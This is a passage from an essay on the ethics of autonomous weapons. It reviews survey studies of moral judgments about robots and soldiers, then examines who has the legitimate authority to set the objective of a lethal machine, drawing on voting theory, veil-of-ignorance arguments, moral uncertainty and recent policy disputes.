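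Chen and Xie also report a result by Kneer and Viehoff (2025) that goes against the idea of the utilitarian robot. In scenarios about sharing out scarce resources, people were more likely to think an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total welfare than to think a human should. Chen and Xie's review of earlier work also reports almost the reverse of what Scheutz and Malle found about means and side effects. According to the review, people expect much the same of humans and robots when the death is a side effect, but are more willing to let robots kill than humans when the victim is used as a means.

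The results are mixed, so it would be rash to give a weapon a more consequentialist rule than a soldier's on the grounds that the public expects it. People's answers seem to depend on whether the question is about permission or blame, how the victim dies, and whether the programmer is mentioned.

### Four million civilians or six million soldiers

Participants in the train and drone studies had to choose between two options. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) examined what people do when they can compromise. Its 1,745 participants considered a war between two foreign countries, A and B, which A is certain to win. In the introductory example, A can fight on conventionally, and 6 million conscripted soldiers will die, about half from each side. Or it can bomb B's civilians until B surrenders, which would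 kill 4 million civilians and almost no soldiers. It can also combine the two, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills.

Each participant answered 21 versions with different numbers, then the same 21 again, except that either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians supported the war. Overall, 71% chose a compromise at least once, and most of them did so repeatedly.

A compromise is a strange answer for someone who adds up lives. If killing the first four civilians to save six soldiers is worth it, so is killing the next four to save six more. Such a person would therefore kill all 4 million civilians if they valued a civilian at less than one and a half soldiers, and none if they valued a civilian at more. A deontologist who accepts an absolute ban on killing civilians would also kill none.

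The compromise is closer to what an ex ante contractualist would choose. If 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers die, everyone faces the same 1 in 2 chance of death, and any other split would give one group a higher chance. This reasoning always leads to equal risk for both groups, but the participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers.

Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers. Slightly simplified, it is

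*v* = √(*αc*) + √((1 − *α*)*s*)

where *c* and *s* are the numbers of civilians and soldiers who survive, and *α* is the weight on civilians. The square roots mean that each additional survivor in a group adds less than the one before, which is why the formula favours compromises. The last column follows from the formula and shows how many soldiers one civilian is worth when equal numbers of each survive.

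| Version | *α* | One civilian is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians support the war, soldiers are conscripts | 0.49 | about 1 soldier |
| Civilians oppose the war, soldiers are conscripts | 0.61 | about 1¼ soldiers |
| Civilians oppose the war, soldiers are volunteers | 0.80 | about 2 soldiers |

The answers were also very consistent. In the version where nobody wanted the war, 71% of participants never contradicted themselves by preferring one outcome in one question and the other in another. Someone answering at random would typically do so about 60 times. The researchers think that the mind has a system for weighing moral values against each other, and that neither inflexible emotions nor deliberate reasoning can explain such consistency. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose theory they were criticising, replied that his theory also allows for compromises. *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides,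 Barbato and colleagues, 2023) answered that it can't explain compromises this consistent.

But a consistent preference can still be wrong. Country A would be bombing civilians on purpose to demoralise the enemy, which the rule of distinction forbids, however many soldiers it saves. A machine that copied the average answer to the introductory example would deliberately kill about 2 million civilians. The researchers also encouraged people to say what they felt was right, which might differ from what they thought was right. That makes sense in a study of intuition, but a designer would want to know what people believe after thinking about it.

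### Cadets who changed their minds

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 US military cadets a shorter version of this war dilemma and asked them to choose one of five options. The cadets had spent three months on a course in which an adviser helped them with simulated command tasks, such as checking targets. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

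| Option | Who dies | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every soldier, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, a minority of the civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of both groups | 5 million |
| 4 | A minority of the soldiers, most of the civilians | 5 million |
| 5 | No soldiers, every civilian | 4 million |

At first, 61% chose one of the three compromises. The adviser then recommended, in writing, minimizing total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. When the adviser next recommended minimizing civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. About half of the 30 returned to their first answer. About a third of all the cadets finished with an answer that protected civilians more than their first one, and only one cadet finished with an answer that protected civilians less.

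These are large shifts for a decision about millions of lives, but it isn't clear how much of the change the advice itself caused. Every cadet got both recommendations in the same order, and no group went without advice. Some cadets may have changed their answer just because being asked again suggested that the first one was wrong. A group that answered three times without advice would show how often that happens, and a group that got the recommendations in reverse order would show whether people follow the latest one.

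After the first recommendation, 49% of cadets advised by the robot changed their answer, as did 48% of those advised by the human. The groups were so small, though, that the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Some cadets were openly suspicious of the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another cadet called the human adviser an idiot.

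Tossell and colleagues call the first recommendation "utilitarian" and the second "deontological". The first label is fair if every death counts equally and nothing else matters. But a cadet could choose option 5 out of loyalty to soldiers. A rule consequentialist like Brandt would probably reject that option, because a rule that let armies wipe out civilians to shorten wars would do terrible harm in the long run.

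The second label fits worse. A deontologist thinks an army must not kill civilians in certain ways, which is different from minimizing civilian deaths. Someone who adds up lives would also choose option 1 if they valued a civilian at more than one and a half soldiers. *Robots in the moral loop* concedes that the design assumed a consequentialist model of moral judgment, because the cadets could choose only between outcomes.

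The cadets' written reasons are better evidence of their moral views than their answers on the scale. One cadet moved towards fewer deaths but stopped short of option 5, because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". That reason sounds like a moral constraint, although the cadet's answer looks like a compromise on the scale.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

Advice from a machine doesn't always have an effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a study funded by the Australian Army. Each trainee watched 12 short video clips while controlling a simulated gun with a mouse. In each clip, a person carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone walked towards or past a friendly soldier, and the trainee had to decide whether to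 shoot. The rules of engagement allowed shooting only if the person clearly had hostile intent.

Some clips had on-screen labels like those from software that recognises objects, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither having labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

In one set of clips, the trainees were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the person had a camera than when the person had a rifle, so they shot people they should have spared. A correct label could have prevented some of those mistakes. But Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may be why the trainees relied on what they saw. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect from the labels.

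The Australian trainees could check the labels by looking at what a person was holding, but the cadets had no such way to check their adviser's guidance on which deaths to minimise. That might explain why the cadets seemed to follow the advice and the trainees didn't, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The pattern would be worrying in a decision-support system, because an officer might ignore the software when it correctly labels a man as holding a camera, yet follow it when it ranks the air strike above the raid.

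### From what people expect to what a machine ought to do

None of these results can show by itself what a machine ought to do. If 80% of people think that a drone should launch, the other 20% may still be right. People also don't always endorse their own answers. In the surveys of national partiality, many Americans favoured compatriots while recognising that this was morally problematic.

Differences in blame are an especially poor guide to whether people want different rules for robots, because people can blame two agents differently for the same wrong. A repairman who freezes at the switch may deserve sympathy, since few people could bring themselves to kill a colleague. That excuses him, but it doesn't show he was right to do nothing. A robot that does nothing has no such excuse, so people can blame it more while thinking both should have diverted the train. In that case, the difference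 in blame is not a reason to give robots a different rule.

There may be good reasons for a machine to follow a different rule from a soldier. For instance, it doesn't need to defend itself, so it can wait longer before firing. But somebody has to choose the rule, and that person has moral duties even if the machine has none. Chen and Xie's version about the engineers is therefore the most relevant of their four to weapons, because the engineers decide in advance and in safety what will happen to other people. However, Chen and Xie's participants were judging a mining company, and might think differently about an army whose machine kills foreigners.

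Surveys are more useful for checking the factual claims that moral arguments rely on. Sparrow's fallback argument is that sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt because most people see it that way. People's aversion to machines making moral decisions gives this claim some support, but those who think a machine can't fully think or feel may just expect it to make mistakes. To test the claim, researchers would need to ask whether people see the robot as an insult to the person it kills, even when it is as accurate as a soldier. They would also need to ask people in the countries where armies are likely to use these weapons, since most participants in these studies were Americans.

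## Who may set the objective?

Even if surveys showed clearly what the public wants from a machine, someone would still need the right to act on the results. Whose welfare counts, whose judgment determines how much it counts, and who has legitimate authority to impose that judgment are three separate questions.

Whose lives count, who can judge well how to weigh them, and who has the authority to give orders are separate questions. Suppose an army is considering a strike on a rocket launcher next to a house. A baby in the house counts as much as anyone but can't judge how to weigh lives. A philosopher in another country might judge this very well but has no authority to give the army orders. The attacking state's defence minister has that authority but might have terrible judgment.

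The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. That can explain why soldiers should obey a commander who sees more of the battle. But authority over soldiers doesn't justify what the machine does to the people in the house, because nobody is asking them to obey. Whoever sets the machine's objective needs a separate justification for that.

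These tests help compare the candidates. *Knowledge* means understanding the facts, including what the numbers don't measure. *Impartiality* means setting the same limit whether the people nearby are foreigners or one's own citizens. *Accountability* means that other people can find out what limit the candidate chose, demand reasons, and punish or remove whoever chose badly.

The fourth test is *acceptability* to those who may be killed. A candidate should be able to justify the rule to each person it endangers, except those who are liable to be killed. The test doesn't require actual consent, because that is too much to ask for and consent from people under threat is worth little. A consequentialist might say that achieving the best total outcome is justification enough, so this test is less neutral than the others.

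### The commander

The commander's best claim to set the objective is knowledge of the plan. The value of destroying a particular launcher depends on that plan, which few other people have seen. A court can also try a commander who breaks the law.

The main objection is that this knowledge doesn't include how much a life is worth. Janina Dill, a scholar of the ethics and law of war, encountered this dispute when she surveyed people with and without military experience about proportionate civilian harm. Three specialists in the law of war, Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen, argued that her scenarios lacked context and that lay people couldn't meaningfully assess an attack.

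Dill agreed in Just Security's *“Proportionate” Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think* that choosing a weapon is a technical matter. But after experts settle such questions, she replied, someone must still decide how much loss of life a military gain can justify. She argued that leaving this decision to officers alone would let citizens escape responsibility for what their army does, and that societies rely on specialists in other fields without letting them settle the underlying moral questions. In Just Security's *A Reply to Janina Dill*, her critics agreed that civilians' views of wartime harm matter, including for an army's legitimacy.

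Dill seems right that weighing lives is not a technical skill. If it were, trained officers should mostly agree, and the wide spread in their answers about the headquarters and the air base suggests that they don't. A commander is well placed to estimate a target's value, but much less so to decide how many civilian deaths a given value can justify. Commanders also belong to one side and tend to value their own troops above enemy civilians.

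### The elected government

An elected government has authority over the army and can be voted out. It can also set one rule for everyone, so civilians' safety doesn't depend on which officer is on duty.

But the people most likely to die usually have no vote. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, in principle, democracies should give a say to everyone whose interests their decisions might affect. By that standard, the eight people next door should be able to vote in the attacking country. No state will allow this, and it wouldn't help them much anyway, because the town's 60,000 people alone could outvote them. A small group that a majority might sacrifice needs a right that the majority can't remove by voting.

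Voters also can't hold a government to account for a limit they have never seen, such as any that American commanders used in Iran. A government could publish the general rule without revealing its targets, but an enemy who knew the exact limit might place that many civilians beside each launcher.

### The developer

The company that builds a model knows more than its customers about how the model fails. It also influences how much weight the model gives to different lives, whether or not anyone has authorised this, because a model can learn in training to favour some nationalities over others. The objection to letting the company set the objective is that nobody elected it and it answers mainly to its owners and customers.

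A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US defence department has made this a practical question. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a *supply chain risk*, a designation that lets the department exclude a supplier, and issued the formal decision on 3 March.

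The government relied on two laws, so there were two court cases. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled against the government. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that she found the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the restrictions under that law remain in force despite the Californian ruling.

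The majority in Washington accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would change Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but they thought the law applied to what the company does, whatever its motives. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

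On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if the Pentagon could blacklist companies for any safeguard it disliked. On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic's request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

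The courts are deciding a question of procurement law, which won't settle who ought to set moral limits on weapons. That depends partly on whether a company only refuses to take part or also tries to control what the army does. A doctor can refuse to assist at executions without claiming authority over criminal law. A company that states its restrictions before the sale is in a similar position, because the government can buy from someone else. But if the company could change the model during a war, it would have some control over military operations, to which it has a very weak claim. A contract could let the company refuse some uses without giving it that control, by fixing the restrictions and the version of the model in advance.

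"All lawful uses" isn't a neutral standard either. The law forbids "excessive" harm to civilians without saying how much is excessive, so the phrase leaves that judgment to the department. The company's objection to fully autonomous weapons still leaves open how decision-support software should rank the air strike and the raid.

### The community of states

A meeting of all governments includes likely attackers and likely victims, so it has a better claim to impartiality than any single government. It can also make rules that bind both sides in a war. But governments at a real conference know whether they would be the stronger side, unlike the nations in the conference Brandt imagined.

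On 29 October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, while nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The vote, held in a General Assembly committee, created no binding rules.

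Three weeks later, governments met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that campaigners wanted a treaty negotiated within a year. The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding document.

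Around 100 countries supported regulation at the conference, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Russian opposition weakened the outcome, Farge reports in Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Ukraine, which Russia is attacking, was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or would have accepted one, LB.ua reports.

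Early on 21 November the conference agreed to a compromise. A News reports that a group of government experts now has two years to draw up an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a weaker verb, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Red Cross called the compromise a missed opportunity, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

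The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Suppose rules are rated from 0 (no new rule) to 10 (a complete ban), and 100 of the 128 members would accept anything up to 8, another 27 anything up to 5, and one nothing above 1. A majority vote could adopt a rule at 8, but a consensus couldn't go above 1, even if the 27 came to accept 8.

If the talks fail, every army goes on setting its own limits. Requiring consensus therefore favours states that want to keep this freedom, since they don't have to persuade anybody. The previous review conference, in 2021, ended similarly, with agreement only to hold ten days of talks the following year. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations.

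Consensus has some value, because a treaty that the main military powers reject won't bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. That would let the majority make strict rules for themselves and put some pressure on the rest.

It still seems odd that a state can veto a rule about killing civilians when the civilians themselves can't block an attack. Governments don't always represent their people well, either, and a dictatorship's vote counts as much as a democracy's. Even a successful treaty would probably only determine which weapons to ban and which to regulate. It might forbid a machine to attack people, as the Red Cross wants, without setting a limit on how many bystanders may die when a machine attacks a launcher.

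### The people at risk

People who live near a battlefield have the most to lose, and they know things about war that officials don't. This gives them a very strong claim to be heard, though not always to decide. Someone who lives next to the launcher may want no attack at all, while someone in the town may want an attack almost regardless of the harm it would do.

In *Distinction, Necessity, and Proportionality*, Dill (2019) asked Afghans how they judged attacks that had harmed them. She interviewed 87 people in Kabul in 2015, all of whom had been injured or lost relatives in attacks they attributed to the American-led coalition. Seventy thought the coalition had harmed them unintentionally, and 24 of those 70 put all the blame on the Taliban or another armed group. None of the 14 who thought the attack was deliberate fully excused the coalition.

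People were also less likely to blame the coalition if they thought it could not have avoided the harm. Among those who thought the harm was unintended, 51 said that more care would have prevented it, and 27% of them placed no blame on the coalition. Among the 17 who thought it was unavoidable, 59% placed no blame on it. Some reasoned that Americans could tell black chickens from white ones from the air, so they should have recognised women and children. Survivors may therefore be less willing to believe that harm was a mistake when an army advertises how precise its machines are.

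The interviewees' views fit the legal rule of proportionality much less well. Most had not considered the attack's military importance. When Dill asked in general terms, 69 of the 77 who answered said that killing civilians could be legitimate in pursuit of a legitimate war aim. But nobody thought the coalition's aims were fully legitimate. One man said, "I would sacrifice my sons for peace, but their purpose is not peace."

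This is close to the revisionists' view that the justice of a war affects whom soldiers may kill. It is also a problem for any army that allows more civilian deaths for more valuable targets, because a target's value to the army may mean nothing to the civilians killed. Dill's interviewees came from two camps for displaced people and don't represent all Afghans. They were also survivors, so the interviews leave out the people with the strongest complaint, those who were killed.

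In *At any cost*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2024) surveyed 1,160 Ukrainians about the harm they would accept to defend themselves, rather than harm from a foreign ally. In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion, participants chose between pairs of strategies that differed in expected deaths, the risk of a Russian nuclear strike, and how much territory and independence Ukraine would keep. They rejected concessions regardless of the expected deaths or nuclear risk.

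Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026), in *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, repeated the experiment with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025. For half of them, the researchers increased the possible harm to as many as 160,000 military deaths in a year and a 45% risk of a nuclear strike. This made little difference. When only one of the two strategies led to a Russian-controlled government, about 76% chose the other, down from 79% in 2022. When neither did, 65% picked the strategy that kept all of Ukraine's territory, down from 72%. People paid much more attention to the number of deaths when both strategies had the same political result.

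Many of these people would rather accept more deaths than Russian rule, so a machine that only minimised deaths would get their priorities badly wrong. But a majority can't accept death on behalf of the other 24%. People more affected by the war were also more willing to give up territory, so the answer depends partly on whom one asks. The survey was also about national strategy, and someone who would fight on whatever the losses might still object to an air strike on the house next door.

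### Letting the public vote

If no single group has a good enough claim, perhaps everyone should have a say. The largest attempt to collect moral preferences about machines is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed almost 40 million of the visitors' decisions, from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

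The researchers found three broad groups of countries. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" group, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" group of mostly Latin American countries. Participants from individualistic cultures cared more about saving the larger number. Those from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. A machine built on these answers would have to follow a world average or vary its ethics by country. Armies often fight abroad, so the second option would leave open which country's preferences should apply.

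In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to use the answers. They modelled the preferences of 1.3 million visitors, averaged the models into one, and used it to predict how these people would vote in dilemmas that none of them had seen. This is a clever solution because a machine can't hold a vote during an emergency.

But the visitors were volunteers, many of them young, educated men. The website also didn't ask about nationality. If it had, the surveys of partiality suggest that voters would have given foreigners less weight, and counting the votes fairly wouldn't have removed that bias. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* points out that designers must decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them before any vote. These are ethical decisions too, so a vote can't entirely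 replace the designers' judgment.

Combining the votes is a problem even if everyone takes part. Suppose voters split into three equal groups:

| Group's main concern | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting its own side | Air strike | Raid | Hold fire |
| Stopping the rockets without bombing a house | Raid | Hold fire | Air strike |
| Avoiding an attack, or at least losing no soldiers | Hold fire | Air strike | Raid |

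Two-thirds prefer the air strike to the raid, two-thirds prefer the raid to holding fire, and two-thirds prefer holding fire to the air strike. Whichever option wins, most people would prefer another. If officials hold the first vote between the air strike and the raid, and the second between the winner and holding fire, the army holds fire. If they start with the raid against holding fire, the air strike wins. So whoever sets the order of the votes can control the outcome.

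The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
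- No single voter always gets their way.

Voting can still be useful despite the theorem if people vote on a single number, such as a limit on civilian deaths, and each prefers limits closer to their own ideal. The median ideal then beats every other limit in a majority vote, and a few extreme answers barely affect it. But the median depends on who votes. In the survey about the enemy headquarters, it was much higher for academics than for officers, and the survey didn't include the people living nearby.

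Another solution is to ask how strongly people care about the options, as well as how they rank them. Somebody then has to compare one person's loss with another's. The economist John Harsanyi suggested how an impartial person might do this.

### A chooser who could be anyone

In the 1950s Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between social arrangements with an equal chance of being each person affected. A rational chooser would pick the arrangement with the highest expected welfare. With *n* people, and *u*ᵢ standing for the welfare of person *i*, that is

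(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

A self-interested person choosing behind a *veil of ignorance* would pick the option with the highest average welfare. If the number of people is fixed, that option also has the highest total welfare, so the choice leads to utilitarianism.

John Rawls also used a veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice*, but he didn't let the choosers assume an equal chance of being anyone. They know nothing about the probabilities, they are choosing for life, and some outcomes might be intolerable. Rawls argued that they would therefore make the worst position as good as possible. He would guarantee equal basic liberties first, then allow economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off.

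In the rocket-launcher case, Harsanyi's chooser could be any of 60,028 people (the townspeople, the eight next door and the 20 soldiers), or 60,031 if the crew counts. If every death is equally bad, the chooser picks the option with the lowest chance of dying. The last row of the table applies Rawls's concern for the worst position to the chance of dying. This stretches his theory, which he designed for the basic institutions of a society.

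| What the chooser compares | A: air strike | B: raid | C: hold fire | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi, leaving out the crew | 1 in 15,007 | 1 in 20,009 | 1 in 10,005 | Raid |
| Harsanyi, counting the crew | 1 in 8,576 | 1 in 10,005 | 1 in 10,005 | Raid or hold fire |
| Harsanyi, only the town and the soldiers | 0 | 1 in 30,010 | 1 in 10,003 | Air strike |
| Highest risk to any one person, leaving out the crew | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 10,000 | Hold fire |

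The veil of ignorance can therefore support every option. It hides which person the chooser will be, but someone has to decide beforehand which people to include. If the attacker includes only its own people, even a fair choice among them leads to the air strike.

The veil also limits which moral reasons can matter. A chooser who cares only about staying alive has no reason to mind whether the army or the rocket crew does the killing, so deontological constraints count only if they have good effects. A deontologist will say that Harsanyi assumed utilitarianism when he designed the choice. Harsanyi could answer that impartiality means concern for everyone's interests, but deontologists dispute that definition.

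Harsanyi objected in 1975 that always guarding against the worst outcome leads to absurd choices. Someone with a dull job in New York would have to refuse a much better one in Chicago, because the plane might crash on the way. Rawls had already said that his rule wasn't meant for small everyday decisions. But an air strike isn't a choice of basic institutions either, so it is unclear how much his theory helps the commander.

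Experiments also give different results depending on how researchers set up the veil. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports that people were more willing to sacrifice one person for several when told they had an equal chance of being anyone in the dilemma. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. It reports that people who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off first. The tasks differ in other ways, and the second involved no deaths. Still, before an army could settle the matter by putting its officers behind a veil, it would have to decide which version to use.

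### If nobody is sure which theory is right

Someone setting the objective may be unsure whether to add up lives at all. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that people should often give weight to several moral theories, much as they weigh uncertain facts, rather than act only on the theory that seems most likely to be true.

Suppose the raid is impossible and the crew's deaths don't count. The commander is 90% confident that all other deaths are equally bad, but thinks there is a 10% chance that killing someone is ten times as bad as letting someone die. Measured in deaths that the army merely fails to prevent, the expected loss is

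- 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6 for the air strike,
- 6 for holding fire.

The commander should then hold fire, even though the more likely theory favours the air strike. But "ten times as bad" can also mean that killing is as bad as the first theory assumes, while letting someone die is only a tenth as bad. The expected loss is then

- 4 for the air strike,
- 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 5.46 for holding fire.

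Now the air strike is better, although the commander's confidence in each theory hasn't changed. To combine two theories, someone has to choose a common scale, because neither theory provides one. MacAskill and his co-authors discuss ways to choose it, but philosophers don't agree on which to use.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) suggests a way to avoid measuring moral theories on a common scale. In an imaginary parliament, each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain. Delegates who oppose killing might accept strikes on remote desert targets in return for a strict rule near houses. This seems sensible for a designer who has to cover many situations at once. But someone still has to decide how many delegates each theory gets, and an officer, a pacifist and a person living next to the launcher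 would divide them very differently.

### Principles that people with different outlooks can accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that designers should look for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, and that they needn't find the true moral theory first. He discusses three ways to find such principles: looking for values that many outlooks already share (such as human rights), choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, and combining people's views through voting or discussion.

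In war, shared values are a promising starting point. Someone who adds up lives, a follower of Walzer, and Harsanyi's chooser can all prefer the raid to the air strike without agreeing on why. Nearly everyone could also accept that an army should check who is in the house, record its reasons, and never target a child on purpose. These principles would rule out much of what goes wrong.

They wouldn't settle how many civilian deaths to accept. Most governments already agree that harm to civilians mustn't be "excessive", partly because the word is so vague. Kasher and Yadlin would still choose the air strike to protect the soldiers, and wouldn't accept that this was unreasonable.

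Later work puts more emphasis on how people reach agreement. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A targeting system needs different standards from a personal assistant. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that an AI system's behaviour must be justifiable to the people it affects, and that fair processes are the way to find suitable principles.

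This fits the test of acceptability well, but it is very hard to achieve between enemies. The people next to the launcher have a stake in the commander's rule, but the two sides share no parliament or court in which to negotiate it. Their government can speak for them before a war, at talks like those in Geneva, but at present they usually have no representative. Independent lawyers or aid organisations could fill that role, though imperfectly, by arguing for lower limits on behalf of foreign civilians, and an army could be required to answer them before it programs a weapon.
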